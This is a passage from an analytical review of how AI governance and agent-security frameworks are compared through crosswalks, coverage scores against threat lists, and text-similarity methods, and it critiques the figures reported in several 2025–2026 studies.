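| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in every document, but each of the first five appeared in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues read as an emerging convergence. The totals are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because they don't show that any document contained all five principles. The top five totals add up to 308, and 84 documents could reach 336 with only four of the five principles each.

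The categories are also broad. "Transparency" covers explainability, communication and disclosure, and the documents differed on what should be disclosed: source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, even investments in AI. A guideline calling for companies to publish source code and one calling for them to explain decisions in plain language both count towards the 73, though a company could meet either and fail the other. The problem is worse for responsibility, which few documents defined. Those that named a responsible party differed on whether it was developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". An operational requirement has to state who must do what, so 60 documents can endorse responsibility without sharing a single requirement.

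Jobin and colleagues also found that the guidelines they reviewed diverged on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, what and whom they apply to, and how to put them into practice. Some of the proposed measures conflict. For example, collecting larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. They wrote that the guidelines "fail to establish a full correspondence between principles and actionable requirements".

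Other reviews from the same year had similar findings. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) found privacy and fairness in 17 guidelines each and transparency in 15, but found the much more concrete idea of certifying AI products in only four. *From What to How* (2019) compared the principles in five well-known documents and described the consensus as fragile, because each set has gaps and uses slightly different terms. One row of its table matches "explicability" in a European proposal with "Be Ethical" in the Beijing AI Principles.

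*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) offered a reason why agreement on principles might never lead to agreement on practice. AI ethics had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics, but AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and duties to patients, a long professional history, proven methods for translating principles into practice, and strong legal accountability. The consensus may therefore hide "deep political and normative disagreement". Later reviews covered more documents, including 200 in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023). A larger sample makes a count of principles more representative, but the count still doesn't show whether the documents agree on practice.

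### UGAF-ITS: from 154 obligations to 12 controls

Recent crosswalks compare individual requirements and controls. The most fully documented, *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), combines ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the NIST AI RMF into one catalogue for intelligent transportation systems. In these systems, AI runs in vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, often under different owners. An operator might have to satisfy all three frameworks for the same junction.

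The procedure has five phases:

1. Extraction: split each framework into items that an assessor could check separately.
2. Coding: label each item by topic, type of duty, kind of evidence, responsible role, lifecycle stage and tier (vehicle, roadside or cloud).
3. Overlap analysis: compare pairs of items using fixed tests.
4. Synthesis: group matching items into unified controls and resolve conflicts.
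5. Evidence mapping: assign each control a main evidence artefact and a tier that can produce it.

Butt and colleagues extracted 154 "source obligations", though many are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 supplied 55 (its 38 annex controls and 17 management-system clauses). The AI Act supplied 37, after they dropped about eight that only regulators or outside assessors can carry out. They took the remaining 62 from NIST's 72 subcategories, leaving out ten on organisational profiling and stakeholder engagement, which come before any control exists.

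The overlap analysis applies three tests to each pair of items. The intent test is whether both items require the same action on the same object, such as a dataset or a risk register. The evidence test is whether a single artefact would satisfy an assessor checking either item. The strictness test is whether every way of meeting one item also meets the other.

| Same object and action? | One artefact enough? | Does meeting one mean meeting the other? | Result |
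|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In both directions | One control with one artefact |
| Yes | Yes | In one direction | The stricter item sets the control; the weaker stays linked to it |
| Yes | No | Any answer | One control with several artefacts |
| Yes | Any answer | In neither direction | The control demands both |
| Same object, different action | – | – | A separate extension, linked to the nearest control |
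| Only an outside body can act | – | – | Excluded at extraction |

Butt and colleagues state that every pair falls under exactly one rule. However, a pair fits two rules if it needs two artefacts and neither item contains the other, so two coders following the same table could record different results.

Their worked example starts with twelve items about datasets, four from ISO/IEC 42001, five from Article 10 of the AI Act and three from NIST. Some cover ensuring that data is relevant, representative and complete, while others cover examining it for unfair bias. These are different actions, so the group is split into two controls. Article 10 is more detailed on data quality than the ISO controls, so the data quality control uses its wording. Article 10(5) allows the processing of sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions. The other two frameworks have no equivalent,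 so it remains a separate extension.

Butt and colleagues arrived at 12 unified controls in eight domains, supported by 20 evidence artefacts. Sixteen of the artefacts serve all three frameworks. They compared the artefacts with a list of 37 documents that an organisation would produce if it handled each framework separately. In the two modelled deployments that use all three tiers, the number of documents falls from 37 to 20, a 45.9% reduction. It falls by 50%, from 36 to 18, for a bus corridor with only roadside and cloud AI, and by 25%, from 16 to 12, for a rural junction with only roadside AI.

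These percentages depend on the list of 37, which Butt and colleagues drew up themselves. A list of 33 would give 39.4%, and a list of 41 would give 51.2%. They also count documents regardless of length, and a technical file that serves three frameworks may be much longer than any document it replaces. (Whether sharing evidence lowers real audit costs is a separate question, for a later section.)

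Nobody outside the team has tested the catalogue, and no practitioner has used it in an audit. Butt and colleagues invented the four deployments from public descriptions of such systems, and no operator supplied data or reviewed the deployments. The team coded the items without measuring agreement between coders, but it plans to have two practitioners label 30 items, with a target kappa of at least 0.70. That study would measure agreement on topic, type of duty and tier, which feed into the merging decisions, but not agreement on the merges themselves.

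The team's software checks that every recorded link leads somewhere, and it reports no broken links. This shows that the catalogue is internally consistent, but not that the links are correct. For example, the catalogue cites ISO annex controls numbered A.12 to A.18, but the annex's nine areas run from A.2 to A.10. Butt and colleagues also write that all 154 items lead to a control, but their coverage rates for the fullest deployment work out to 141 items. The other 13 concern matters such as internal audits, product registration and stakeholder engagement.

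### Why 154 to 12 does not mean 92% redundant

Going from 154 items to 12 controls is a reduction of 1 − 12 ÷ 154, or 92.2%, which Butt and colleagues call a consolidation ratio. They don't claim that 92% of the three frameworks repeats the rest, and their sensitivity test shows why that would be wrong.

| How items were grouped | Controls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| By topic only | 8 | 94.8% |
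| By object and action (the published version) | 12 | 92.2% |
| By object and action, within each framework separately | 36 | 76.6% |

In the last row, no item merges with an item from another framework, so none of the 76.6% reduction comes from overlap between frameworks. Most of the 92% reduction therefore comes from sorting each framework's own items under a few headings. Three documents with no duties in common would also show a 92% reduction if someone sorted their 154 items under 12 headings.

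The number of headings is partly a matter of choice. The versions with eight and twelve controls scored the same on the other structural measures, but Butt and colleagues preferred twelve because it separates activities that happen at different stages, such as assessing a risk and treating it. Their survey of earlier work includes two unified catalogues from other teams, with 39 and 42 controls, that also draw on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the AI RMF.

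A merged control can also leave a company with a lot of extra work. The catalogue's single control for system documentation combines ISO/IEC 42001's general requirement for "documented information" with the list of contents in Annex IV of the AI Act, which includes training methods, datasets, design choices and evaluation procedures. A company with a minimal ISO file would still have to write most of the Annex IV material. On human oversight, the Act and the ISO standard each have requirements that the other lacks. The unified controls include all of them, so merging shortens the list of controls without removing any duties.

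Redundancy also depends on which framework is the baseline, and the ratio doesn't account for this. In Butt and colleagues' reading, an organisation that meets Article 10 on data quality also meets the ISO controls on data. Those controls are redundant if the Act is the baseline, whereas Article 10 makes existing duties more specific if the baseline is the ISO standard. Measuring the share of new requirements would therefore require choosing one framework as the baseline and counting how many items fell under each merging rule. The rules in the table record most of the information needed for that count, so Butt and colleagues' data could support a better measure than the 92%.

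### Crosswalks that count topics and links

Less detailed crosswalks are more common. In 2025, West, Hubbard and Friedman published one for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy organisation. They compared two groups of documents under the four functions of the NIST AI RMF. The operational group consisted of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF itself and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The high-level group included the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, White House executive orders and the "Secure by Design" principles. West and colleagues found "significant commonalities" and concluded that the frameworks complement one another.

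Separating the operational documents from the high-level ones is sensible, but using the AI RMF's functions as categories biases the comparison towards agreement. Govern, Map, Measure and Manage are broad enough to hold almost any advice about AI, and the AI RMF fits them by construction. Two documents can both have entries under "Manage" even if their recommendations are entirely different. The crosswalk is more useful for finding where each document discusses a subject than for showing that the documents are redundant.

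Forrester, a research and advisory company, mapped the 39 controls in AEGIS, its own framework for securing AI agents, against five outside frameworks. It reports that 80% of the controls map to at least four of the five and that 15 map to all five.

| Outside framework | AEGIS controls linked to it | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 39 | 100% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 39 | 100% |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs (a list of threats to language models) | 34 | 87% |
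| EU AI Act | 29 | 74% |
| MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI) | 21 (20 elsewhere in the same post) | 54% |

The percentages Forrester calls coverage measure the share of AEGIS that has some link to each framework, not the share of each framework that AEGIS contains. Forrester's own figures don't support its conclusion that a programme aligned with AEGIS is also aligned with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. AEGIS makes 49 distinct references to the AI RMF, which has 72 subcategories. Even if each reference is to a different subcategory, about a third of the subcategories have no link to AEGIS.

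Some of the links are probably loose. The most cited item, with 29 citations, is ISO clause 8.1 on operational planning and control, which is so general that nearly any control on running an AI system could be linked to it. Forrester itself cautions that controls in different frameworks share many words but can differ significantly in context.

Every AEGIS control maps to at least two older frameworks, but the figures don't separate equivalent controls from loosely related ones, so they can't show whether AEGIS is new. Forrester has a commercial reason to stress the links, because a framework that appears to satisfy five others is easier to sell. The post that reports the figures also invites clients to book a guidance session and promotes a Forrester conference.

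### Comparisons that look at agents

Two comparisons from 2026 deal with agents directly and reach different pictures of what is missing.

In *Governance by Design*, Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation compares frameworks on a sixteen-cell grid taken from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. The grid divides each of these functions into four. Ruan's table rates five frameworks: NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, UC Berkeley's risk profile for agents, IMDA's framework, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and the EU AI Act. The text examines the first four cell by cell.

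All five frameworks address the cell for production and quality control, which includes testing and security. None addresses investment or "kinship and socialization", the cell for how new members learn a society's norms. Ruan attributes these gaps to the frameworks treating agents as tools that an organisation deploys, rather than as members of a society who might accumulate their own resources.

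The scores count topics, and that count can differ widely from the number of requirements. Ruan gives the Council of Europe treaty strong coverage in twelve cells and the AI Act in eleven, while the three documents written for agents get three or four each. Yet the treaty places broad obligations on states, which carry them out through national law, and Ruan accepts that it can't govern agents directly. A company looking for practical steps would get more from IMDA's advice on approval checkpoints, which adds nothing to IMDA's score once its cell is full. The documents also fill their shared cell with different material: NIST's initiative with work on agent identity, the Berkeley profile with adversarial testing, and the treaty with articles on reliability and risk management.

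An empty cell is a gap only if Parsons' list is the right one for agents. Ruan calls the grid a design heuristic and notes that other schools of sociology would produce different grids. The ratings are also one person's judgement. The finding that all five frameworks deal with testing and security would probably hold under any scheme.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues started instead from a list of AI risks, the Eticas taxonomy, and linked it to 18 outside frameworks. Unlike Forrester, they labelled their links, using W3C's terms for exact, close, broader, narrower and related matches. They rarely used "exact". For the risk that a system gives protected groups worse outcomes, they recorded ten links to eight frameworks, nine of them close and none exact. Their reason is that a harm is a different kind of thing from an activity such as an impact assessment.

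On bias, privacy and security, at least ten of the 18 frameworks have a close or exact match. On the risks specific to agents, the four frameworks that the text credits with direct coverage, all from 2025 or later, are:

- AIUC-1, a standard with controls for agents that auditors can assess
- the Cloud Security Alliance's agent profile of the AI RMF
- OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications
- IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a general catalogue with a section on agents

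The first three were designed to address agents specifically. The AI Act and the AI RMF have only weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none. However, the summary table also shows a close match to AIR 2024, a list of 314 risks that researchers extracted from earlier regulations and company policies. If the table is right, a framework from before 2025 covered at least one agent risk directly.

Each cell in the table shows the best match for any risk in a category, so a single close match makes the whole category look covered. The agent category includes only risks specific to agents, such as unintended tool use and cascading failures between agents. The AI Act's rules on human oversight and security apply to many agents, but they appear under other headings. The mapping is therefore good evidence that older frameworks rarely name agent-specific risks, but those frameworks may still impose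 duties on people who run agents.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also ran one comparison in the opposite direction, which few publishers do. They looked in their own taxonomy for each of the twelve risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI. The taxonomy covered seven directly, four partially, and one, intellectual property, not at all. They reported intellectual property as a gap instead of claiming a weak match. Eticas's own auditors made all these links by hand, so an outside check would still be worthwhile.

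### Dhiman's objection, tested on one pair

Dhiman argues that control-level tables hide three differences between frameworks that no mapping can remove. The frameworks differ in legal status. They also differ in what they govern, which may be a particular system and the parties responsible for it, the process of managing risk, or a whole organisation. Finally, they differ in how they define risk. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list, while under the AI RMF an organisation measures risk in context, so the two methods can give different results for the same system.

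Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 9 of the AI Act both call for risk assessment. Butt and colleagues merge them into one control, and Dhiman's table lists them in the same row. Suppose a bank develops a credit-scoring system and runs a customer-service chatbot, both within the scope of its ISO management system.

The two provisions differ in legal status, as Dhiman describes. Article 9 will bind the bank because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, whereas Clause 6.1 applies only because the bank wants a certificate. Butt and colleagues used August 2026 as the start date for the legal duty, but Dhiman reports that an EU agreement in May 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. The postponement changed what the crosswalk means in practice, although its text is still accurate.

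Article 9 and Clause 6.1 govern different things, so meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other, even where a crosswalk maps them together. If the bank does thorough, continuous risk work on credit scoring but ignores the chatbot, it can satisfy Article 9 but will fail Clause 6.1. If it reviews all its AI once a year under a sound general process, it may satisfy Clause 6.1 but will fall short of Article 9, which requires risk management throughout the system's life.

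The bank's tests might show that the scoring system is accurate and fair, and its managers might reasonably rate the remaining risk as low, but the system is still high-risk in law and every resulting duty still applies. Dhiman advises recording both the managers' rating and the legal classification, and never letting the favourable rating replace the legal one.

So neither provision contains the other, and the right label is "intersects with". Butt and colleagues treated Article 9 as the stricter of the two and linked Clause 6.1 to it as the weaker item. Under their own rules, this pair should have produced a control that requires both. Their main scenario would not have revealed the problem, because every component in it is high-risk. At a bank with a mix of systems, a compliance officer who relied on the stricter item could overlook the chatbot.

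For this pair, Dhiman is right that the usual table misleads, mostly because it links headings such as "risk assessment". A row that states who must assess which systems, how often and against what criteria would show the differences in scope and in what counts as risk. Legal status would still need its own column. The objection is a strong reason to write out requirements in full before comparing them, but a weaker one to give up on control-level crosswalks.

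Dhiman doesn't reject them either. He proposes his own unified taxonomy, with eight domains and five layers that keep purpose, subject, risk, controls and evidence separate, but he has not tested it in the field. Like Butt and colleagues, he expects one bundle of evidence to serve several frameworks. In the bank's case, a single risk register could hold the continuous entries for credit scoring and the lighter ones for the chatbot, even though the two requirements are not equivalent.

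### What a place on NIST's list means

Publishers sometimes cite a crosswalk's presence on NIST's website as a sign that it is sound. Apart from the OLIR catalogue, NIST keeps a list of crosswalks to the AI RMF, most of them by outside organisations. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, a crosswalk must link the AI RMF to a resource that is free to use online, reflect the AI RMF accurately, and contain no advertising. NIST staff check each submission against these conditions before posting it.

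The accuracy condition covers only how the crosswalk describes the AI RMF. The conditions don't require staff to check the account of the other document, the strength of the links or whether a second coder would agree. NIST states that listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other resource or that either document comprehensively covers the other. A company whose framework is listed can fairly say that NIST found no misstatement of the AI RMF, but not that NIST considers the framework equivalent, complete or new.

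Listed crosswalks can also be out of date. The one that includes the EU AI Act dates from January 2023, about a year and a half before the EU adopted the final law, so it uses the proposed text. Other entries cover ISO standards and guidance from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001. As of June 2026, none of the listed crosswalks was specific to agents.

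## Scoring frameworks against lists of agent threats

An analyst can score each framework's coverage, the fraction of threats on an outside list that it addresses, instead of linking frameworks to each other. This suits documents that are hard to map to one another, such as a law and a security checklist. It also takes less work, since comparing 16 frameworks in pairs would take 120 crosswalks, while scoring them takes 16 passes through one list.

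These results can help auditors. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, assessing an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 alone gives only a partial assessment, so auditors also need to use a framework written for agents. But a coverage score depends on who wrote the list of threats, how finely they divided it, and what they counted as addressing a threat.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

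*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats in systems where several agents share tools, memory or messages. The paper was a response to NIST's request for information on agent security.

The team began with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. It then prompted a generative AI model to find threats to each component, and the model produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review, and the team revised or removed candidates that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, and many of the items group several narrower threats.

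Each framework received one of three scores on each item:

- 1: minimal guidance
- 2: moderate, indirect coverage
- 3: a direct and specific mitigation

A framework covers an item if it scores at least 2 on that item. The table shows eight of the 16 frameworks. Some figures in the last column follow from counts that Nguyen and colleagues give in their text.

| Framework | Publisher | Covered (2 or 3) | Specific guidance (3) |
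|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Security Initiative | OWASP | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | US Department of Defense | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA/SHIELD | Two authors at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| ATLAS | MITRE | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Multilayer Framework | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| AI RMF | NIST | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| AI Accountability Framework | US Government Accountability Office | 40.9% | 0% |
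| Responsible AI Guidelines | US Defense Innovation Unit | 6.2% | 0% |

OWASP leads on both measures, but it has specific guidance for only 28 of the 193 threats. Most of the coverage the study counts is indirect. The clearest case is the Accountability Framework, which dates from 2021, before agents were a product. Nguyen and colleagues write that it contains no specific technical controls. It still covers 79 threats, all with a score of 2, because its general duties to monitor a system and keep records are relevant to many threats.

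The choice of threshold also changes the ranking. If only scores of 3 counted, ATLAS would move from fourth place to second, and the NIST entry would pass both the Defense Department's toolkit and ATFAA/SHIELD. The last column is more useful for a company looking for instructions, though a company could use the third to check whether its general policies leave out a subject entirely.

Non-determinism, a model's tendency to behave differently on the same input, has the lowest mean score across the 16 frameworks, at 1.231. Data leakage (1.340) and the exploitation of trust between agents (1.369) come next. Memory poisoning has the highest mean, 1.578. Nguyen and colleagues set 2 as the minimum expected average, but no framework reached it across the full list of threats. OWASP came closest with 1.798.

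Five items scored 1 for every framework:

- exploitation of efficiency optimisation and resource limits
- data leakage through the state of a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search
- non-determinism in Monte Carlo tree search
- non-determinism in hierarchical task network planning, another planning method
- "other" risks of trust exploitation between agents

Three of the five items concern two specialised planning methods, which many agents may never use. The last is a catch-all category, and it is hard to see how any framework could give direct, specific guidance on "other" risks. These items are therefore weak evidence of an urgent gap, though Nguyen and colleagues present them as the areas where new frameworks are most needed.

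### Problems with the list and the scores

Nguyen and colleagues did not rank a framework of their own, which removes one source of bias. But they wrote the list of threats, and its design affects the results.

The prompts required the AI model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI systems. This was meant to exclude threats that NIST had already addressed, including those in the AI RMF and in AI 100-2, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Those two documents make up the "NIST AI RMF" entry in the ranking. The study therefore tested NIST's work on a list meant to leave out the threats it handles best, so the 48.7% doesn't measure how well NIST covers agent threats in general.

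Even so, 48.7% is surprisingly high for such a list. Nguyen and colleagues credit AI 100-2 with naming some of the listed threats directly, so the filter clearly missed some. Lenient scoring probably explains part of the rest. A working filter would be valuable for studying novelty, because other frameworks' coverage of a list without NIST's material would show what they add to NIST.

The entries also differ in size. OWASP's consists of five documents, from a threat taxonomy to a regulatory mapping, while most of the others are single publications. NIST's profile for generative AI has its own entry, although it is a companion to the AI RMF. Combining the two could raise NIST's coverage but not lower it. Narrow documents are also at a disadvantage. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners on securing AI data scores above 1 on 19 items, but its scope is limited to protecting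 data.

Every item counts equally, so a subject divided into more items has more weight in the score. Injection has seven items, while non-determinism has 34. The three largest categories have 34 items each and make up 53% of the list. They also have the three lowest averages, possibly because dividing a subject finely produces obscure items that few frameworks mention. Items also differ in breadth. A framework gets the same credit for an item on agents that game their specifications, which contains more than 90 narrower threats, as for one on approval workflows, which contains three.

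One of the ten parts of the technical description covers NVIDIA's NeMo software, and many of the narrower threats name NVIDIA tools or popular agent programming libraries. A government framework that avoids naming products will tend to lose points on these items even if its general rules cover them.

The scores are also hard to check. The exercise required 193 × 16 = 3,088 judgements, and the method description doesn't name the scorers or report how often two of them agreed. Scorers would be most likely to disagree at the boundary between "minimal" and "moderate, indirect", which determines every coverage figure. The published taxonomy describes only six of the 16 workflow items that the study scored, so a second team could not repeat that part of the scoring.

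Finally, the list contains plausible threats rather than observed ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the work as an initial version. Rankings based on small differences, such as the two percentage points between ENISA and NIST, deserve little weight.

### Does any framework cover most of a category?

Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". Their own results contradict this.

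Suppose a framework covered no more than half of each category. With categories of 21, 34, 7, 19, 16, 34, 34, 12 and 16 items, it could cover at most:

*10 + 17 + 3 + 9 + 8 + 17 + 17 + 6 + 8 = 95 items*

That is 49% of the list. OWASP covers 126 items, so it must cover most of at least one category. So must the next four frameworks in the table, which cover 98 to 120 items each.

The category averages lead to the same conclusion. OWASP averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, so fewer than half of those items scored 1. If half or more had, the average could not exceed 2, even if all the others scored 3. The same reasoning applies to ATLAS on trust exploitation and on workflow architecture, where its averages are also above 2.

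The sentence in the abstract may be a garbled version of a different finding. In a chart caption, Nguyen and colleagues note that no category reaches a mean of 1.6 across the 16 frameworks, the level at which they consider most frameworks to give meaningful coverage. This describes the typical framework, so it can be true even if the best framework covers most of a category. They don't explain why they chose 1.6, and a mean doesn't show how many frameworks provide any coverage. A mean of 1.5 could come from eight frameworks scoring 2 or from four scoring 3, with the rest at 1. It is safer to cite the study's results and leave out the sentence in the abstract.

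### Why coverage is not novelty

Even perfectly accurate coverage scores would not show which frameworks cover threats that others miss. Suppose a list has ten threats. Framework A covers six, and Framework B covers five of the same six. Framework C has the lowest score because it covers only two, but A misses both.

| Framework | Threats covered | Coverage | Added to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% | – |
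| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 0% |
| C | 7, 8 | 20% | 20% |

B ranks well above C, yet a company that already uses A would gain no coverage from B. The useful figure for that company is added coverage:

*added coverage = threats that F covers and no baseline document covers ÷ all threats on the list*

Anyone with the individual scores can work it out:

1. Choose the baseline documents and the lowest score that counts as covered.
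2. Draw up a table with a row for each threat and a column for each framework, and mark the threats each framework covers.
3. Cross out every row that any baseline document covers.
4. Count the new framework's marks in the remaining rows, and divide by the total number of rows, including those crossed out.

Like the share of new requirements, added coverage depends on the baseline. If a fourth framework, D, covered the same two threats as C, C would add 20% to A alone but nothing to A and D together. D would also add nothing to A and C, although dropping both C and D would lose the two threats. A figure for threats that only one framework covers can therefore make two useful but similar frameworks both look worthless. Adding frameworks one at a time and stating the order avoids this mistake.

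In the totals from Nguyen and colleagues, five items have no coverage, so the 16 frameworks together cover 188. OWASP covers 126 of these, and the other 15 frameworks add the remaining 62, or 32% of the full list. The totals don't show which of the 15 add the most. The Defense Department's toolkit covers 120 items, and between 0 and 62 of those could be missing from OWASP. A company that already follows OWASP therefore can't tell from the ranking whether the second-place toolkit would add more than a framework near the bottom.

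*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) is a smaller example with enough detail for the full calculation. It lists 38 categories of threat to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting agents to tools and data, and reports which categories five security tools cover. The tools are software products rather than frameworks, but the calculation is the same.

| Tool | Categories covered | Covered by no other tool |
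|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI MCP Scanner | 4 | 1 |
| MCP-Scan | 4 | 2 |
| Akto MCP Proxy | 4 | 0 |
| Promptfoo MCP Proxy | 3 | 1 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 2 | 1 |

Akto ties for the highest coverage, but the other four tools cover all its categories. AI-Infra-Guard has the lowest coverage but includes one category that the others miss. Together, the five tools cover ten distinct categories. Shen and colleagues give the combined figure as "at most 18", which is more than the 17 reached by adding the five counts without removing overlaps.

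Added coverage can miss improvements in detail. If the baseline scores 2 on a threat and a new framework scores 3, the new framework gets no credit because the baseline already covered the threat. Yet the new framework may have turned a vague duty into a usable instruction. A fuller report would separately count the threats whose scores a framework raises from 1 and those whose scores it raises from 2 to 3. The second count would roughly correspond to requirements that make the baseline more specific.

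Added coverage also doesn't capture differences between duties that address the same threat, such as testing an agent for hijacking before deployment and requiring human approval for its payments. Finding those differences still means comparing the requirements themselves.

### When authors score their rivals

Many published comparisons appear in papers that propose a new framework, and the authors score the older ones against their own.

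MCP-38 is better supported than a list of plausible threats, because Shen and colleagues kept only threats that someone had demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. Their comparison table is much less informative. It rates four existing frameworks on features such as how specific they are to MCP.

| Framework | Specific to MCP? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Low | Partial |
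| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Medium | Partial |
| MITRE ATT&CK (a catalogue of attacks on computer systems) | None | Indirect |
| NIST AI RMF | None | None |
| MCP-38 | Full | 38 enumerated categories |

A list written for one protocol will always score highest on specificity to that protocol. The coverage column also gives a verdict in every row except the last, where it gives a count. MCP-38 covers all 38 categories because it defines them.

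Shen and colleagues link the threats in MCP-38 to the two OWASP lists. Their table places each of the 38 threats under at least one item on each list, and all ten items on each list are covered. They write that three threats have no OWASP counterpart, but the table places all three under OWASP's supply chain categories. By this mapping, MCP-38 adds no coverage at the level of OWASP's headings. Its contribution is detail, such as separating direct from indirect prompt injection because the two need different methods of detection. The table doesn't label how close each link is, so some matches may be loose.

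Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) are more restrained in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They propose the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which assigns risks and controls to an agent according to what it can do, such as run code or make payments. Two of them work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They compare ARC with three alternatives using words, without totals. They rate ARC "Strong" on agent-specific matters, but they give OWASP's and Google's guidance the same rating, and they state that ARC has not been evaluated empirically.

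The row on gaps is less balanced. For the rivals, it lists gaps in content: OWASP's guidance is thinner on governance, Google's has few concrete tests, and an academic proposal by Engin and Hand lacks detail on implementation. The only gap Khoo and colleagues list for ARC is that it hasn't been evaluated, but they say none of the other three has been formally evaluated either. Readers also can't check a rating of "Strong" or use it to work out how much coverage a framework adds. ARC has a numbered risk register, so someone could score the rivals against it item by item, though ARC would again have an advantage because it supplied the list.

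Other proposals also compare existing work on criteria that favour their own. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reports "coverage advantages" over ATLAS, OWASP's list for language models and ENISA's threat report, because it alone combines security, privacy, fairness and reliability. Catalogues designed for security would necessarily cover less by that measure. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* compares existing approaches on eight dimensions of its own choosing. It faults Microsoft's risk assessment because its scoring is not a formal system of executable rules, which is what the paper proposes.

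When a paper compares its new framework with older ones, the comparison mostly restates the reason for writing the new one. The assessment of the older frameworks may still be accurate, since a new framework should do something they don't, and its authors have usually studied that gap closely.

Assessments of the same framework can also conflict. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents the company's own framework, lists agent orchestration among the gaps in ATLAS and states that ATLAS does not prescribe controls. Nguyen and colleagues give ATLAS the highest average of all 16 frameworks on trust exploitation and workflow architecture, and credit it with specifying mitigations. Part of the disagreement may be over whether listing a mitigation amounts to prescribing it. The answer affects the scores, since a 3 requires a direct and specific mitigation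 and ATLAS received that score 19 times.

Using a list from someone with no competing framework would remove much of the bias. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes how the MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks, sectors and actors they address. Among 684 US federal documents, security, robustness and governance risks received more attention than most socioeconomic, environmental and emerging risks. The initiative also asked 272 experts to rate the severity of each risk and how vulnerable different sectors are to it. The list covers AI in general, so it would need more detail on agents, but similar ratings could replace the assumption that all 193 threats matter equally.

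## Comparing frameworks with text similarity and language models

Comparing even a short framework with a large catalogue can give coders thousands of pairs of requirements to check. Software can shorten the list by counting the words two texts share, by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), or by having a language model judge each pair. All three methods make mistakes that distort a count of new requirements. A requirement looks new if the software misses its counterpart in the catalogue, and redundant if the software matches it to an unrelated one.

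### Word overlap

The simplest measure is Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either text.

*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|*

The result runs from 0 to 1. The table compares two sentences with the baseline requirement "The agent must log every tool call".

| New sentence | Shared words | Different words in total | Overlap |
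|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may log every tool call | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Keep a record of each action the system takes | 1 | 15 | 0.07 |

These scores rank the two sentences in the wrong order for a study of novelty. Replacing "must" with "may" turns the duty into an option, so an organisation that logs nothing would still comply. The sentence about keeping a record means nearly the same as the baseline, but the only word they share is "the". Many programs delete common words such as "the", "must" and "may" before comparing texts, which would raise the first score to 1 and cut the second to 0.

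A refinement called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives more weight to rare words. In its basic form, for a collection of N texts of which n contain the word:

*weight = number of times the word appears in the text × log(N ÷ n)*

In a collection of 100 requirements for agents, "agent" might appear in 90 and "credentials" in five. One use of "credentials" would then count about 28 times as much as one use of "agent". Sharing the word "agent" would no longer be enough to make two requirements match, but the method still can't connect "log" with "record".

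Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, tested how well plain keyword matching could reproduce their own links between requirements from four cybersecurity and privacy standards. Keyword matching had an F1 score of about 0.30 out of 1, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links found). Word overlap is more useful for finding near-verbatim passages, which can suggest that one document drew on another.

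### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Developers train an embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers, usually several hundred numbers long. Software then compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

*cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)*

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the cosine. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.

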